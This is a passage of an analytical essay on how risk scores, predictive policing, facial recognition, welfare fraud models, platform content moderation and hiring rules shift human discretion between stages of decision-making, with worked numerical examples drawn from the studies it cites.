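The state's limit covers only the first column. Riley found that officers could get around it by writing to the court about aggravating or mitigating circumstances without recording an override. In one jurisdiction with no formal override policy, the head of pretrial services brought cake to the judges' meetings and arranged for supervisors' written accounts to go into each file. Kentucky scores defendants centrally, but its officers write reports on defendants' finances and past conduct, which can also persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation.

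This looks like substitution, and Riley suggests that standardising the scores may only move the variation to a later stage. But officers were probably writing to judges about defendants long before anyone capped overrides. To show that the cap moved discretion into these remarks, we would need to know how many officers wrote them before the cap, or compare officers near the 15% limit with those well below it. Virginia's database might make the second comparison possible.

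### What an observer in the patrol car can tell us

Brayne and Christin (2020), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, make the broader claim that predictive algorithms displace discretion to less visible and therefore less accountable parts of an organisation. They based this conclusion on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Staff in both places feared that the technology would devalue their experience and let managers watch them more closely, and they resisted by dragging their feet and obscuring the data. Riley, reviewing similar earlier research, mentions police who ignored the software's "hot spot" recommendations and others who interfered with their cars' antennae so that managers couldn't listen in.

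The two workplaces also differed in that police officers were under direct pressure to use the algorithms, while the legal professionals could ignore them without consequences. Brayne and Christin attribute this to differences in hierarchy and managerial oversight. The difference also suggests that hidden workarounds are more likely where managers check compliance, as with patrol officers, who may have to resist quietly because they can't openly ignore a score.

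Ethnography is good at finding this kind of behaviour because datasets don't record tampered antennas, and an observer can ask the officer why it happened. Similar findings from other sites make the practices more credible. *The uberization of policing* describes officers deciding for themselves how far to trust and use predictions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the study of judges' selective use of pretrial scores, notes that earlier qualitative research consistently found some court staff using scores much more than others.

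However, the claim that discretion *moved* compares the periods before and after the software was introduced, and an observer who arrived afterward saw only the second. Officers already decided whom to stop, and hid things from their managers, before predictive policing existed. More fieldwork of the same kind would not show what changed, though interviews with people who remember the old system might help a little. Brayne and Christin provide strong evidence that discretion survives in places managers rarely see, but weaker evidence that algorithms moved it there.

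In one case the rules of the scoring system itself provide some of the missing evidence. Brayne (2023), in *Predictive Policing*, a presentation to New Mexico legislators that draws on fieldwork with the Los Angeles police, sets out a points system for identifying people likely to be involved in violent crime:

| | Points |
|---|---|
| Violent crime | 5 |
| Gang affiliation | 5 |
| Prior arrest with a handgun | 5 |
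| Parole or probation | 5 |
| Every police contact | 1 |

An officer explained that someone might be stopped for jaywalking one day and for not using a turn signal the next, "so that's two points". Suppose two people on parole each have a prior handgun arrest, so they each start with 10 points. One lives in a heavily patrolled area, where officers stop them five times in a few months. Their score is now 15, the same as if they had also committed a violent crime.

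Officers always had discretion over whom to stop. Once a stop earns a point, that choice also affects whom other officers will watch next month. If the list limits whom officers can choose to watch, they regain some of that discretion through their stops, even if they stop the same people as before. How much they regain depends on how closely they follow the list, which we can't learn from the scoring rule.

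The same loop can apply to places. A Life & Letters (2020) article on Brayne's work explains that an algorithm that learns from past arrests will recommend more patrols where police have made the most arrests, and those patrols will then make more arrests there. Records can also hide the judgments behind them. *Towards a Sedimentology of Information Infrastructures* describes an officer who took a young boy for a pickpocket because of what was on the screen, which no longer showed what had happened in the street. The paper argues that a label in a database makes suspicion seem more objective, though officers can still doubt it.

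### New Jersey's police made fewer minor arrests

New Jersey allows the comparison over time that the fieldwork lacks, and the choices made there before a case reached court mostly improved. On January 1, 2017, the state nearly abolished money bail and introduced the PSA. After an arrest, a police officer can issue a summons, which lets the person go home with a court date, or seek a warrant, which means jail until a first hearing within 48 hours. An officer who wants a warrant, or isn't sure, has to generate a PSA score. The court uses the score again at the hearing.

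Researchers at the nonprofit MDRC studied about 1.8 million arrests from 2009 to 2017. Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, used an interrupted time series. They fitted a trend to the monthly figures from January 2009 to June 2016, extended it through 2017, and compared this prediction with what happened. They left out the second half of 2016 because training and local pilots had already begun. The results for July 2017, smoothed over neighbouring months, were:

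| | Predicted | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arrests | 17,444 | 15,264 | −12.5% |
| Arrests on indictable charges (roughly, felonies) | 7,513 | 7,855 | +4.6%, not significant |
| Arrests on lesser charges | 10,076 | 7,409 | −26.5% |
| Lesser charges, public order only | 3,231 | 1,378 | −57.3% |
| Summonses, as a share of indictable cases | 48.6% | 56.7% | +8 points |

Public-order charges include loitering and gambling, so police were making far fewer arrests for very minor offences. Arrests on indictable charges rose by 342, which was within the range of ordinary error and much smaller than the drop of 2,667 in lesser charges. They should have risen much more if police had been replacing minor charges with serious ones to get people in front of a judge. For serious charges, officers also used more summonses, and the share of cases begun by warrant fell significantly in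 13 of the 21 counties.

Fewer people stayed in jail as well. Among those arrested on indictable charges in 2017, 7% were in detention after the final release decision, compared with a predicted 22%. Slightly more people went to jail at first, because people could no longer pay bail at the police station, but most left sooner.

The change in policing also altered who reached the court. Among people arrested on warrants, 48% had a high risk score, compared with a predicted 34%, and 48% were Black, rather than 43%. If officers stop bringing in the mildest cases, the remaining group will look more serious, and its racial mix can change too, so these figures don't show that defendants had become more dangerous or that police had become harsher toward Black people. A judge who kept the same standards might then seem to have become stricter. Anderson and colleagues therefore limited their analysis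 of the courts to indictable charges, whose number had hardly changed.

### A risk tool among many other changes

Not all of this can be credited to the PSA, because the reform also created detention without bail, a monitoring programme for released defendants, and time limits for prosecutors. It also changed how police obtained warrants. Previously, an officer took the person's fingerprints, phoned a judicial officer and described the evidence. Now the officer also had to generate a score and send a file, usually after a prosecutor or police supervisor had looked at it. In terms of the caseworker's choice described earlier, a warrant now took more effort and was more likely to attract questions.

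The score is especially unlikely to have directly caused the largest change. Officers typically issue summonses for minor public-order offences, and they don't need a score to do so. Anderson and colleagues suggest that paperwork, closer oversight and a change in culture may have contributed. Other policies may have contributed too. Newark was reducing its use of stop-and-frisk under an agreement with the federal government, although the statewide pattern looked much the same without Newark's county.

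The evidence for the score is stronger for warrants. In May 2017 the state attorney general lowered the minimum score for officers to seek a warrant from 4 to 3, on a scale that goes up to 6. In the second half of the year, the proportion of warrants moved back toward its old level. The new cut-off may well have caused this, but Kentucky's judges also gradually returned to their old habits without any such change. The state could have separated the two explanations by introducing the cut-off in some counties before others. It could have staggered the score and the new paperwork in the same way.

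The reform also gave prosecutors new discretion, this time on purpose. A judge can detain someone before trial only if the prosecutor asks. In cases with a warrant and an indictable charge, the outcome of the first hearing matched the tool's recommendation 63% of the time and was stricter 24% of the time. More than a third of the mismatches arose because prosecutors sought detention that the tool had not recommended. Yet far fewer people were detained than under money bail, so in this case giving prosecutors more power did not cancel the benefits of the reform.

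Arnold Ventures, which developed the PSA, funded the study, though MDRC describes its work as independent. The results cover only the first year and don't include missed court dates or new crimes. Still, the drop in minor arrests is large and goes against the assumption that tightening one stage of a process must make an earlier stage worse.

### Whom do the police search for?

A police officer using facial recognition software gives it a photo of an unknown person, for example from a shop's security camera, and it returns similar faces from a database. Developers have worked to make such software equally accurate for different racial groups, but equal accuracy doesn't determine whose photos officers submit.

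Suppose the software wrongly identifies an innocent person in 2% of searches, whatever the group. Police run 100 searches for suspects from group A and 900 for suspects from group B, and every wrong match comes from the suspect's own group. The software will then wrongly identify 2 people from A and 18 from B. If the developer halves the error rate, the numbers fall to 1 and 9. That is a worthwhile improvement, but members of B still make up nine tenths of the people wrongly identified. Past arrests also affect who is at risk of a mistake, because software that searches a mugshot database can only identify people who have been arrested before.

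Detroit's police department publishes counts of its facial recognition searches. In roughly the first half of 2020 it reported 70 searches, and 68 of the photos showed Black people, in a city where a little under four fifths of residents are Black. Police in New Orleans began using the technology under new rules in 2022, and records show that they ran far fewer searches, nearly all of them for Black suspects.

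We can tell from these logs who bears the risk of a wrong match, but not whether officers chose unfairly. Detroit allowed searches only for certain serious crimes, and the suspects in those crimes may not have resembled the city's population. Cameras may also be more common in some neighbourhoods than others. To judge the officers' choices, we would need a list of every case where they had a usable photo, including those where they decided not to search.

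Arrest figures have a different weakness. If cities with facial recognition have larger racial disparities in arrests, the software may have increased them, or cities that already had large disparities may have been more likely to buy it. Comparing arrests before and after adoption would help, especially if the comparison included similar cities that never adopted the software. Even then, it would not separate the effect of the software from the effect of officers' choices. A fair test of debiasing would also track searches before and after the software became more accurate for one group.

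### Why did Amsterdam's bias reverse?

Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare model, should have removed much of this discretion over who gets scored. According to the city's entry in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, all applications went through the model during the 2023 pilot. The bias nevertheless reversed between the test data and live use, and it ended up resembling that of the caseworkers the model was meant to replace. The city had measured their errors too, as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts:

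| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, test data | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, test data | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

Staff could still refer an application that the model had not flagged, but such a referral would not count as one of the model's flags. Any caseworker bias in these referrals therefore can't explain why the flags were biased. The published accounts contain no figure for how often staff made such referrals.

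Staff could also have affected the result in another way, because investigators decided which flags were wrong. Experts' re-examinations of applications in the test phase had no consequences for anyone, but the investigations in the pilot were real. If investigators became more reluctant to find fault with Dutch applicants or with women, more of the flags in those groups would have counted as mistakes. This is possible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

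The training data are a more likely explanation. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations of people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, and this kind of selection can produce the residual unfairness described earlier. More than half of the people in the training data counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the wider population. Reweighting corrected a bias that the city had measured on one set of people, so the correction for bias against non-Dutch applicants would overshoot if the live applications had less of that bias to begin with. This could explain the reversal by nationality, but less easily the one by sex, because the city hadn't tried to correct for bias by sex.

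Some of the reversal may also have been due to chance. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. If half came from men and half from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the 22% higher rate the city found for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 wrongly flagged men. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The real numbers may differ, but a summary by openresearch.amsterdam also calls the city's bias analysis inconclusive.

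According to that summary, the model seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and the share that were justified barely improved. The accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers still screened applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers, while according to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. If these parallel reviews took place, the city could compare them with the model's flags.

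Reweighting also made the model less fair to full-time parents, and this was visible before the pilot began. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged, and correcting for nationality widened the gap. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had warned the city that fairness for migrants as a whole might not protect groups among them, such as migrant women. The gap widened without caseworkers changing anything, so this too was an effect of the model and its data rather than of displaced discretion.

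The city could still learn more by running the original model on the pilot's applications. If that model also flagged too many Dutch applicants, then something other than the reweighting reversed the bias. The test would be incomplete, because investigators learned the truth mainly about applications that the reweighted model had flagged. Investigating a random sample of the others in the same way would have made the test much more informative.

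## Which posts get reviewed when content moderation is automated?

In late 2021, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules on posts, according to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (2022). The Board, a panel that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, points out that even at 99% accuracy, Meta would make a million mistakes a day. People can check only a small fraction of these decisions, so a lot depends on who chooses which ones.

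### The route of one post

Suppose a woman in a Facebook support group writes "men are trash". Her post could go through these steps:

| Step | Who chooses | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| A user reports the post, or software detects it | Users, and the engineers who build the software | The share of removed posts that software found first |
| Software scores the post | Engineers, through the examples they train it on | Nothing about individual posts |
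| A cut-off turns the score into an action | Policy staff and executives | News that a cut-off has changed, but not its value |
| The post waits in a queue | Managers, who decide how many reviewers to pay for and what they see first | Very little |
| A reviewer keeps or removes the post | Often a contractor | Total removals |
| A specialist team takes another look | Staff with wider discretion | Occasional totals |
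| The author appeals | The author, then another reviewer | Numbers of appeals and restored posts |

The post might never get past the cut-off for human review. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) report in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* that in mid-2019 Facebook began letting software delete hate speech without a human reviewer. If a reviewer did see the post, they could not see the surrounding comments or the author's profile, which the company withheld for privacy. They would have to judge the words without knowing that the author had been describing an abusive partner.

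Only specialist teams, not ordinary reviewers, may keep a post up because it is newsworthy, or because it breaks the letter of a rule but not its purpose. These exceptions are rare. In the year to June 2025, Meta documented 44 newsworthiness decisions, 20 of them for politicians, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

### Moving a cut-off

A platform can change what its reviewers see without changing its classifier, the software that scores posts. Suppose 6,000 posts a day score above 0.60 for hate speech, and some are in a smaller language that the classifier handles with less confidence:

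| Score | Posts | Posts that break the rules | Posts in the smaller language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,000 | 800 | 300 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 400 |

At first the platform automatically removes the 2,000 posts that score above 0.90, 250 of them wrongly, and sends the other 4,000 to reviewers. After complaints about mistakes, it raises the cut-off to 0.95. The software now removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, has risen from 87.5% to 95%, although every post has the same score as before.

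The review queue grows by a quarter, from 4,000 posts to 5,000. The number of posts in the smaller language grows by three quarters, from 400 to 700, so the few reviewers who read that language now have much more influence over what its speakers can say. This displacement happens even if every reviewer applies the same standard as before.

If the platform can review only 4,000 posts, managers also have to choose which 1,000 to leave out. They could instead send reviewers only the posts that users report. If users report one in ten, the queue shrinks to 500 posts, all chosen by users, and the other 4,500 stay up.

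### Extra review for 660,000 accounts

Under Meta's cross-check programme, the classifier and ordinary reviewers could flag posts from selected accounts but couldn't remove them. The programme's lists held more than 660,000 accounts and pages in October 2021, according to the Oversight Board's call for public comments.

A flagged post went to a regional team that knew the language. If that team thought the post broke the rules, a specialist team reviewed it again. Hard cases could continue to policy, communications and legal staff, and then to the company's senior leaders. The post stayed up throughout, and the process ended as soon as anyone found the post acceptable.

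Suppose each reviewer independently recognises a real violation 90% of the time. A flagged post that breaks the rules would then come down 81% of the time after two further reviews, and 66% after four. The extra reviews also make it less likely that a post that follows the rules will be removed, which was their stated purpose. Meta told the Board that it generally considered wrongful removals the more important mistake to prevent, because of the "perception of censorship".

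Meta explained the programme by pointing to people such as journalists in conflict zones. But it had no comprehensive system for choosing which journalists or human rights defenders to protect, and left this to individual staff who knew the region. It had clearer criteria for government leaders and business partners. One consideration was how senior an executive would have to get involved if Meta made a mistake. The Board could not check who benefited most, because Meta refused to share the names and took almost five months to provide even limited data about the accounts.

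Decisions on listed accounts took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Meta said the longest waits were for less severe violations. However, when the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of someone without their consent, the images reportedly stayed up for over a day and received 56 million views. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog.

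In 2021 Meta began extending cross-check to other users' posts. An algorithm ranked flagged posts by factors such as their likely reach and the chance that the flag was wrong. The same regional teams reviewed these posts, but only after they had dealt with the listed accounts. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, Meta went ahead with the original decision. Reviewers found that 70% to 80% of the posts they reached were acceptable. The rate was probably lower for posts they didn't reach in time, since the ranking put likely mistakes first, but the Board is surely right that Meta was still removing many acceptable posts.

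The Board's findings are good evidence that some users had much better access to discretion than others. Meta deliberately gave that discretion to the specialist teams, so the findings don't show that automation moved it there by accident. They also don't show how well the teams used it. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

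### The same rules with fewer automatic deletions

In 2020 Facebook changed which posts its software deleted without changing its rules on what was banned. The rules treated contempt for white people or men like contempt for any other group, and insults such as "men are pigs" were common and easy to detect. According to an internal document from April 2020, cited in a 2021 *Washington Post* article in the Press Herald, roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to removal was contempt, disgust or claims of inferiority aimed at white people and men. In 2019, by contrast, 55% of the posts users reported as most harmful targeted Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people.

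Facebook's researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. They proposed that software should automatically delete only direct threats against anyone and the worst attacks on five groups. Users could still report everything else to human moderators. Executives rejected most of the plan in February 2020. The company says it did so because software would have stopped deleting some attacks on other groups, such as women. People involved also described a fear of conservative backlash.

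The executives did approve one part. The software stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, which cut deletions by about 10,000 a day, according to Dwoskin and colleagues. These comments still broke the rules, but their removal now depended on somebody reporting them, which moved discretion from the classifier's designers to Facebook's users.

We don't know how much difference the users made, because neither article gives the number of those 10,000 posts that users reported or that moderators removed. The 2019 figures suggest that users' reports may have been a better guide to serious hate speech than the classifier. But some Black users complained that removals of their posts were still increasing. One page owner had learned to write "wipipo" instead of "white" when discussing racism, so the text that reaches a classifier also depends on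 which words people have learned to avoid.

Outsiders had little chance of measuring any of this. The lead auditor of a civil rights review that Facebook had commissioned said the company told her it didn't record which groups hate speech targeted, though its own researchers had already been counting hate speech by target group.

### More speech and fewer reports than expected

Meta went much further in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that its filters, which had looked for any violation, would focus on illegal and severe ones. Meta would wait for users to report the rest. The filters would also "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta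 turned off some of the automated systems that made the most mistakes, raised cut-offs, and in some cases required several reviews before a removal.

At the same time, Meta loosened its restrictions on speech about gender and sexual identity and ended its use of fact-checkers in the United States, as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) recounts. It also began recommending more political content. A drop in removals could therefore have come from constraints on Meta's classifiers, from looser rules, or from changes in what people saw and wrote.

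The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, compared the six months before the change with the six months after. According to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, while user reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. The figures for user reports probably count posts that Meta removed after a report, since Meta publishes the share of removals it made before anyone reported the post. If so, user reports led to 17% of removals after the change, up from 8%.

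Their share doubled mainly because the software removed so much less. The extra half a million removals made up for only about 3% of the drop. Some of the other posts may have become acceptable under the new rules. Still, if users had stepped in wherever the software stopped, we would expect a much larger increase.

CCDH also used language models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, as ASIS International (2026) reports. But the total number of comments in the sample also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, and adjusting for this changes the picture:

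| | Comments before | Comments after | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats and hate became about 70% more common per comment, while harassment did not become more common. Much of the increase in threats and hate came from the larger number of comments, though a lawmaker who receives four times as many threats is worse off whatever the cause. The study had no comparison platform, and its classification was only about 79% accurate. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025. Both claims could be true, because Meta's figure covers all its platforms and counts only what its current rules forbid.

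### Fewer mistakes, by Meta's count

Meta reported that its mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025 and were down by more than 75% in the next quarter. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta did not explain how it calculated the first figure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave worldwide precision for the first time, at more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%.

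A platform can raise precision just by removing less, as in the example with the cut-offs. Precision also ignores harmful posts that stay up. Prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to posts that break the rules, is more useful for that. It stayed about level for most kinds of violation, but violent and graphic content on Facebook became much more common. The later figures in this table are from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026):

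| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and work to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

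Meta also acknowledged that its efforts to reduce mistakes had caused an increase in harmful content between April and June 2025. This is unusually direct evidence that constraining the classifiers left more of it up. But we can't attribute the whole rise to the constraint, because partway through, Meta changed how reviewers label posts, and news events also affect what people share.

### Who does the reporting?

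A user who sees an abusive post can report it, block the author or scroll past, and users don't have to be consistent. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, argues that this makes reporting generally less reliable than automated enforcement. If one community reports insults quickly and another has given up on reporting, moderators will see more of the posts that offend the first, even if they treat every report alike.

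People can also organise to report someone they dislike. The Oversight Board says extra review could guard against mass reporting of innocent posts, but not how often this happens. Meta's integrity reports don't show how many people file user reports or how often moderators reject them, so we can't tell whether Meta has given influence to millions of ordinary users or to a much smaller number of determined ones.

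Platforms also influence reporting, because they design the forms. A longer form would probably reduce the number of reports even if the rules and the classifier stayed the same. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give users an accessible way to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), a law firm's note, advises companies to simplify these procedures or risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue.

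### Language models take over part of the queue

In early 2025, Meta was using language models to take posts out of review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rules. This gives moderators more time for difficult cases, but the models also help determine which posts people never review. Later that year, a newer model detected fake celebrity accounts better than Meta's existing software and human reviewers did. Meta now plans to reduce human review wherever models can do the work well.

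Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. Part of that drop could come from a change in measurement, because Meta announced in March 2026 that it would also use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. If similar models both look for violations and estimate how many remain, any kind of post that they all overlook will be missing from both counts. Meta could check for this by having people label a random sample of posts without seeing the models' answers.

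### Can appeals reveal the mistakes?

The DSA gives users in the EU a right to appeal to the platform and then to an independent body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* uses the platforms' own reports to calculate a reversal rate of 39% for the second half of 2025.

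These high rates are compatible with Meta's estimate that about one removal in ten is wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal half of the wrongful removals and a tenth of the others, which makes 50 + 90 = 140 appeals. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 50 of the 140, or about 36%, although only 10% of its removals were mistakes.

Independent bodies reverse an even larger share, overturning 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, in disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. At one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, the rate was over three quarters in its first reporting period. But TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that some users won by default because the platform never sent the Centre the post. The Commission's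 half-year figures also cover only about 1,800 disputes, so the people who got that far were probably unusually persistent or had unusually strong cases.

Most published figures concern posts that a platform acted on. With narrower filters, however, an abusive post can stay up because nobody reports it. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe also accepts disputes about posts that platforms have left up, but somebody has to notice the post and complain. The EU's public database of moderation decisions has no record of posts that no one acted on. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of how eight platforms use automation, retrieved 439 million records from that database, covering four months, so its data leave out those posts too.

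These totals also depend heavily on Meta's rules. According to the Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than removing content reported as illegal. To separate the effects of the 2025 filters and the new rules, Meta could randomly sample posts from before and after the change and have reviewers judge each post under both sets of rules. If posts that break both sets now stay up more often, the narrower filters are probably the reason, because looser rules can't be. Posts that break only the old rules would show how much Meta chose to allow.

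## What happens when hiring tools are debiased or information is hidden from recruiters?

Researchers can test employers more directly than they can test a social media platform. They can send two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count the replies. In 2015, Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr used this method to study a limit on what employers could ask applicants.

Many American job application forms ask applicants to tick a box saying whether they have a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws remove this question but allow a background check later, such as after the first interview in New Jersey or after a conditional job offer in New York City. Supporters hoped the laws would also reduce unemployment among Black men, who are more likely to have a conviction. But employers who lack information may keep their mistaken beliefs, as in the maths-score example, so they might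 start using race to guess who has a conviction.

### Fifteen thousand invented applicants

Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, describe sending about 15,000 online applications from invented young men to entry-level jobs, mostly at chain shops and restaurants. They sent some before the laws took effect in New Jersey and New York City, and some after. The applicants came in pairs, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically white name, and a random half of them had a felony conviction. At stores that had asked about convictions and then removed the question, the callback rates were:

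| | Before, no conviction | Before, with a conviction | After, conviction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 13.8% | 8.8% | 15.0% |
| Black applicants | 12.7% | 8.4% | 11.0% |

Before the laws, applicants of either race who had a conviction got about a third fewer callbacks than those who didn't, and race made little difference. Afterwards, managers treated white applicants as if none of them had a conviction, while the callback rate for Black applicants was between the old rates for people with and without convictions. White men with convictions gained the most, and Black men without convictions got fewer callbacks than before.

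The published version of Agan and Starr's *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* estimates that white applicants received 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before the laws removed the conviction question from job applications, and 43% more after. Because callbacks also vary with the season, Agan and Starr compared stores that removed the question with stores that had never asked it. The white advantage grew by 3.2 percentage points at the stores that removed the question and shrank by about half a point at the others, so the laws seem to have widened the gap by about 3.7 points. Head offices mostly design the forms and local managers choose whom to call, so the managers had not decided whether the law would affect their own store.

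The managers could have made better guesses about who had a conviction. The form also showed whether an applicant had a GED, a certificate for people who didn't finish high school. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by a research network that specialises in field experiments, notes that a GED predicts a conviction much better than race does. Yet callbacks did not depend on whether the applicant had a GED or a diploma. Employers also seem to have overestimated how much conviction rates differ by race.

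However, the experiment's design makes the gap grow more than it would among real applicants. Half of the fictitious applicants of each race had a felony conviction, whereas Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25% of Black Americans and 6% of everyone else have one. With the national proportions, the rates in the table imply a gap of 1.9 points before the laws and 4.0 after, so the gap would roughly double instead of growing fivefold. The proportions among young men seeking entry-level work probably differ from both the experiment's and the national ones.

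In this case bias stayed at the same stage and grew. The same managers decided whom to call, but once they couldn't see convictions, race had a larger effect on their decisions.

### From callbacks to jobs

The experiment's applicants were fictitious and couldn't attend interviews, so it couldn't show who would have been hired. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, looked at employment instead. They used 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, and differences in when places adopted ban-the-box laws. Among men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, they estimated that the laws reduced employment by 3.4 percentage points for Black men and 2.3 points for Hispanic men, though the second result was only marginally significant.

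Two details fit the idea that employers were guessing which applicants had convictions. Older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have been in prison recently, became more likely to have a job. The effect on young Black men was smaller where Black people made up more of the population, perhaps because employers there could hardly avoid all young Black applicants.

But the main result has not held up well. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had coded the laws. The estimate from the Current Population Survey hardly changed, but the much larger American Community Survey now showed no detectable effect. Doleac and Hansen had argued against relying on the larger survey because it changed its employment questions in 2008, but a real effect of more than three points should be visible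 in both.

Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the analysis to 2019. They also found a drop in employment of three to four points for young Black men up to 2014, but then a rise of two points, and no significant effect over the whole period. The early drop came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs. Those jobs are a small part of the job market, so it's hard to believe the laws reduced employment so much. Laws covering private employers, like the ones Agan and Starr studied, were rare before 2014.

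Employers may also have ignored the laws. Kaestner and Wang cite a finding that 21% of businesses around Minneapolis and St Paul still had the question on their forms in 2016, when it was illegal.

The laws may not have helped people with convictions much either. In 2013 Seattle barred public and private employers from asking about criminal records until after an initial screening. In *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, Rose (2021) used linked court and earnings records for about 300,000 people in Washington State to compare people in and around Seattle with people elsewhere in the state. Rose found that the law had almost no effect on employment or earnings. For people leaving prison, the data were precise enough to detect a change in employment of less than one percentage point.

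Rose suggests two explanations. Employers may have turned people down after a background check, in which case the rejections moved to a later stage of hiring. Or people with convictions may already have been applying to employers who didn't mind, so the law had little to change. Employment records don't show who applied for which jobs, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

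### Résumés without names

Employers can also hide applicants' identities from their own recruiters. France passed a law in 2006 requiring anonymous applications but never enforced it. In 2009 the government decided to test the idea first, through the public employment service. According to J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France*, the service invited firms with more than 50 employees to take part, and 1,005 of them (62%) agreed. It then randomly assigned these firms to receive either ordinary résumés or résumés without names, addresses, ages, photos and similar details. The researchers followed 1,268 applicants.

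Minority applicants fared worse when résumés were anonymous. They were 13 percentage points less likely than other applicants to get an interview, compared with 2.4 points less likely when résumés were not anonymous. The gap in hiring also widened by 3.7 points.

Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, attribute the harm to minority applicants partly to which firms volunteered. Under the ordinary procedure, the firms that took part were more likely to interview and hire minority applicants than the firms that refused. They had also been giving less weight to employment gaps and other bad signs when the applicant was from a minority. Without names, recruiters could no longer use their discretion in minority applicants' favour in this way. The bias grew at the interview stage rather than moving elsewhere, and some of the loss carried through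 to hiring. The result might have been quite different among the firms that refused.

A Swedish trial went better. Between 2004 and 2006, two districts of Gothenburg's city administration used anonymous applications to decide whom to interview. Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007), in *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, compared them with a third district that kept the normal procedure, using data on 3,529 applicants for 109 positions. The estimates below adjust for qualifications and experience:

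| Difference in percentage points | Normal procedure | Anonymous procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, women compared with men | −6.0 | +2.8 |
| Interviews, non-Western compared with Swedish origin | −8.9 | −0.4 |
| Job offers, women compared with men | −3.8 | +2.9 |
| Job offers, non-Western compared with Swedish origin | −2.1 | −2.4 |

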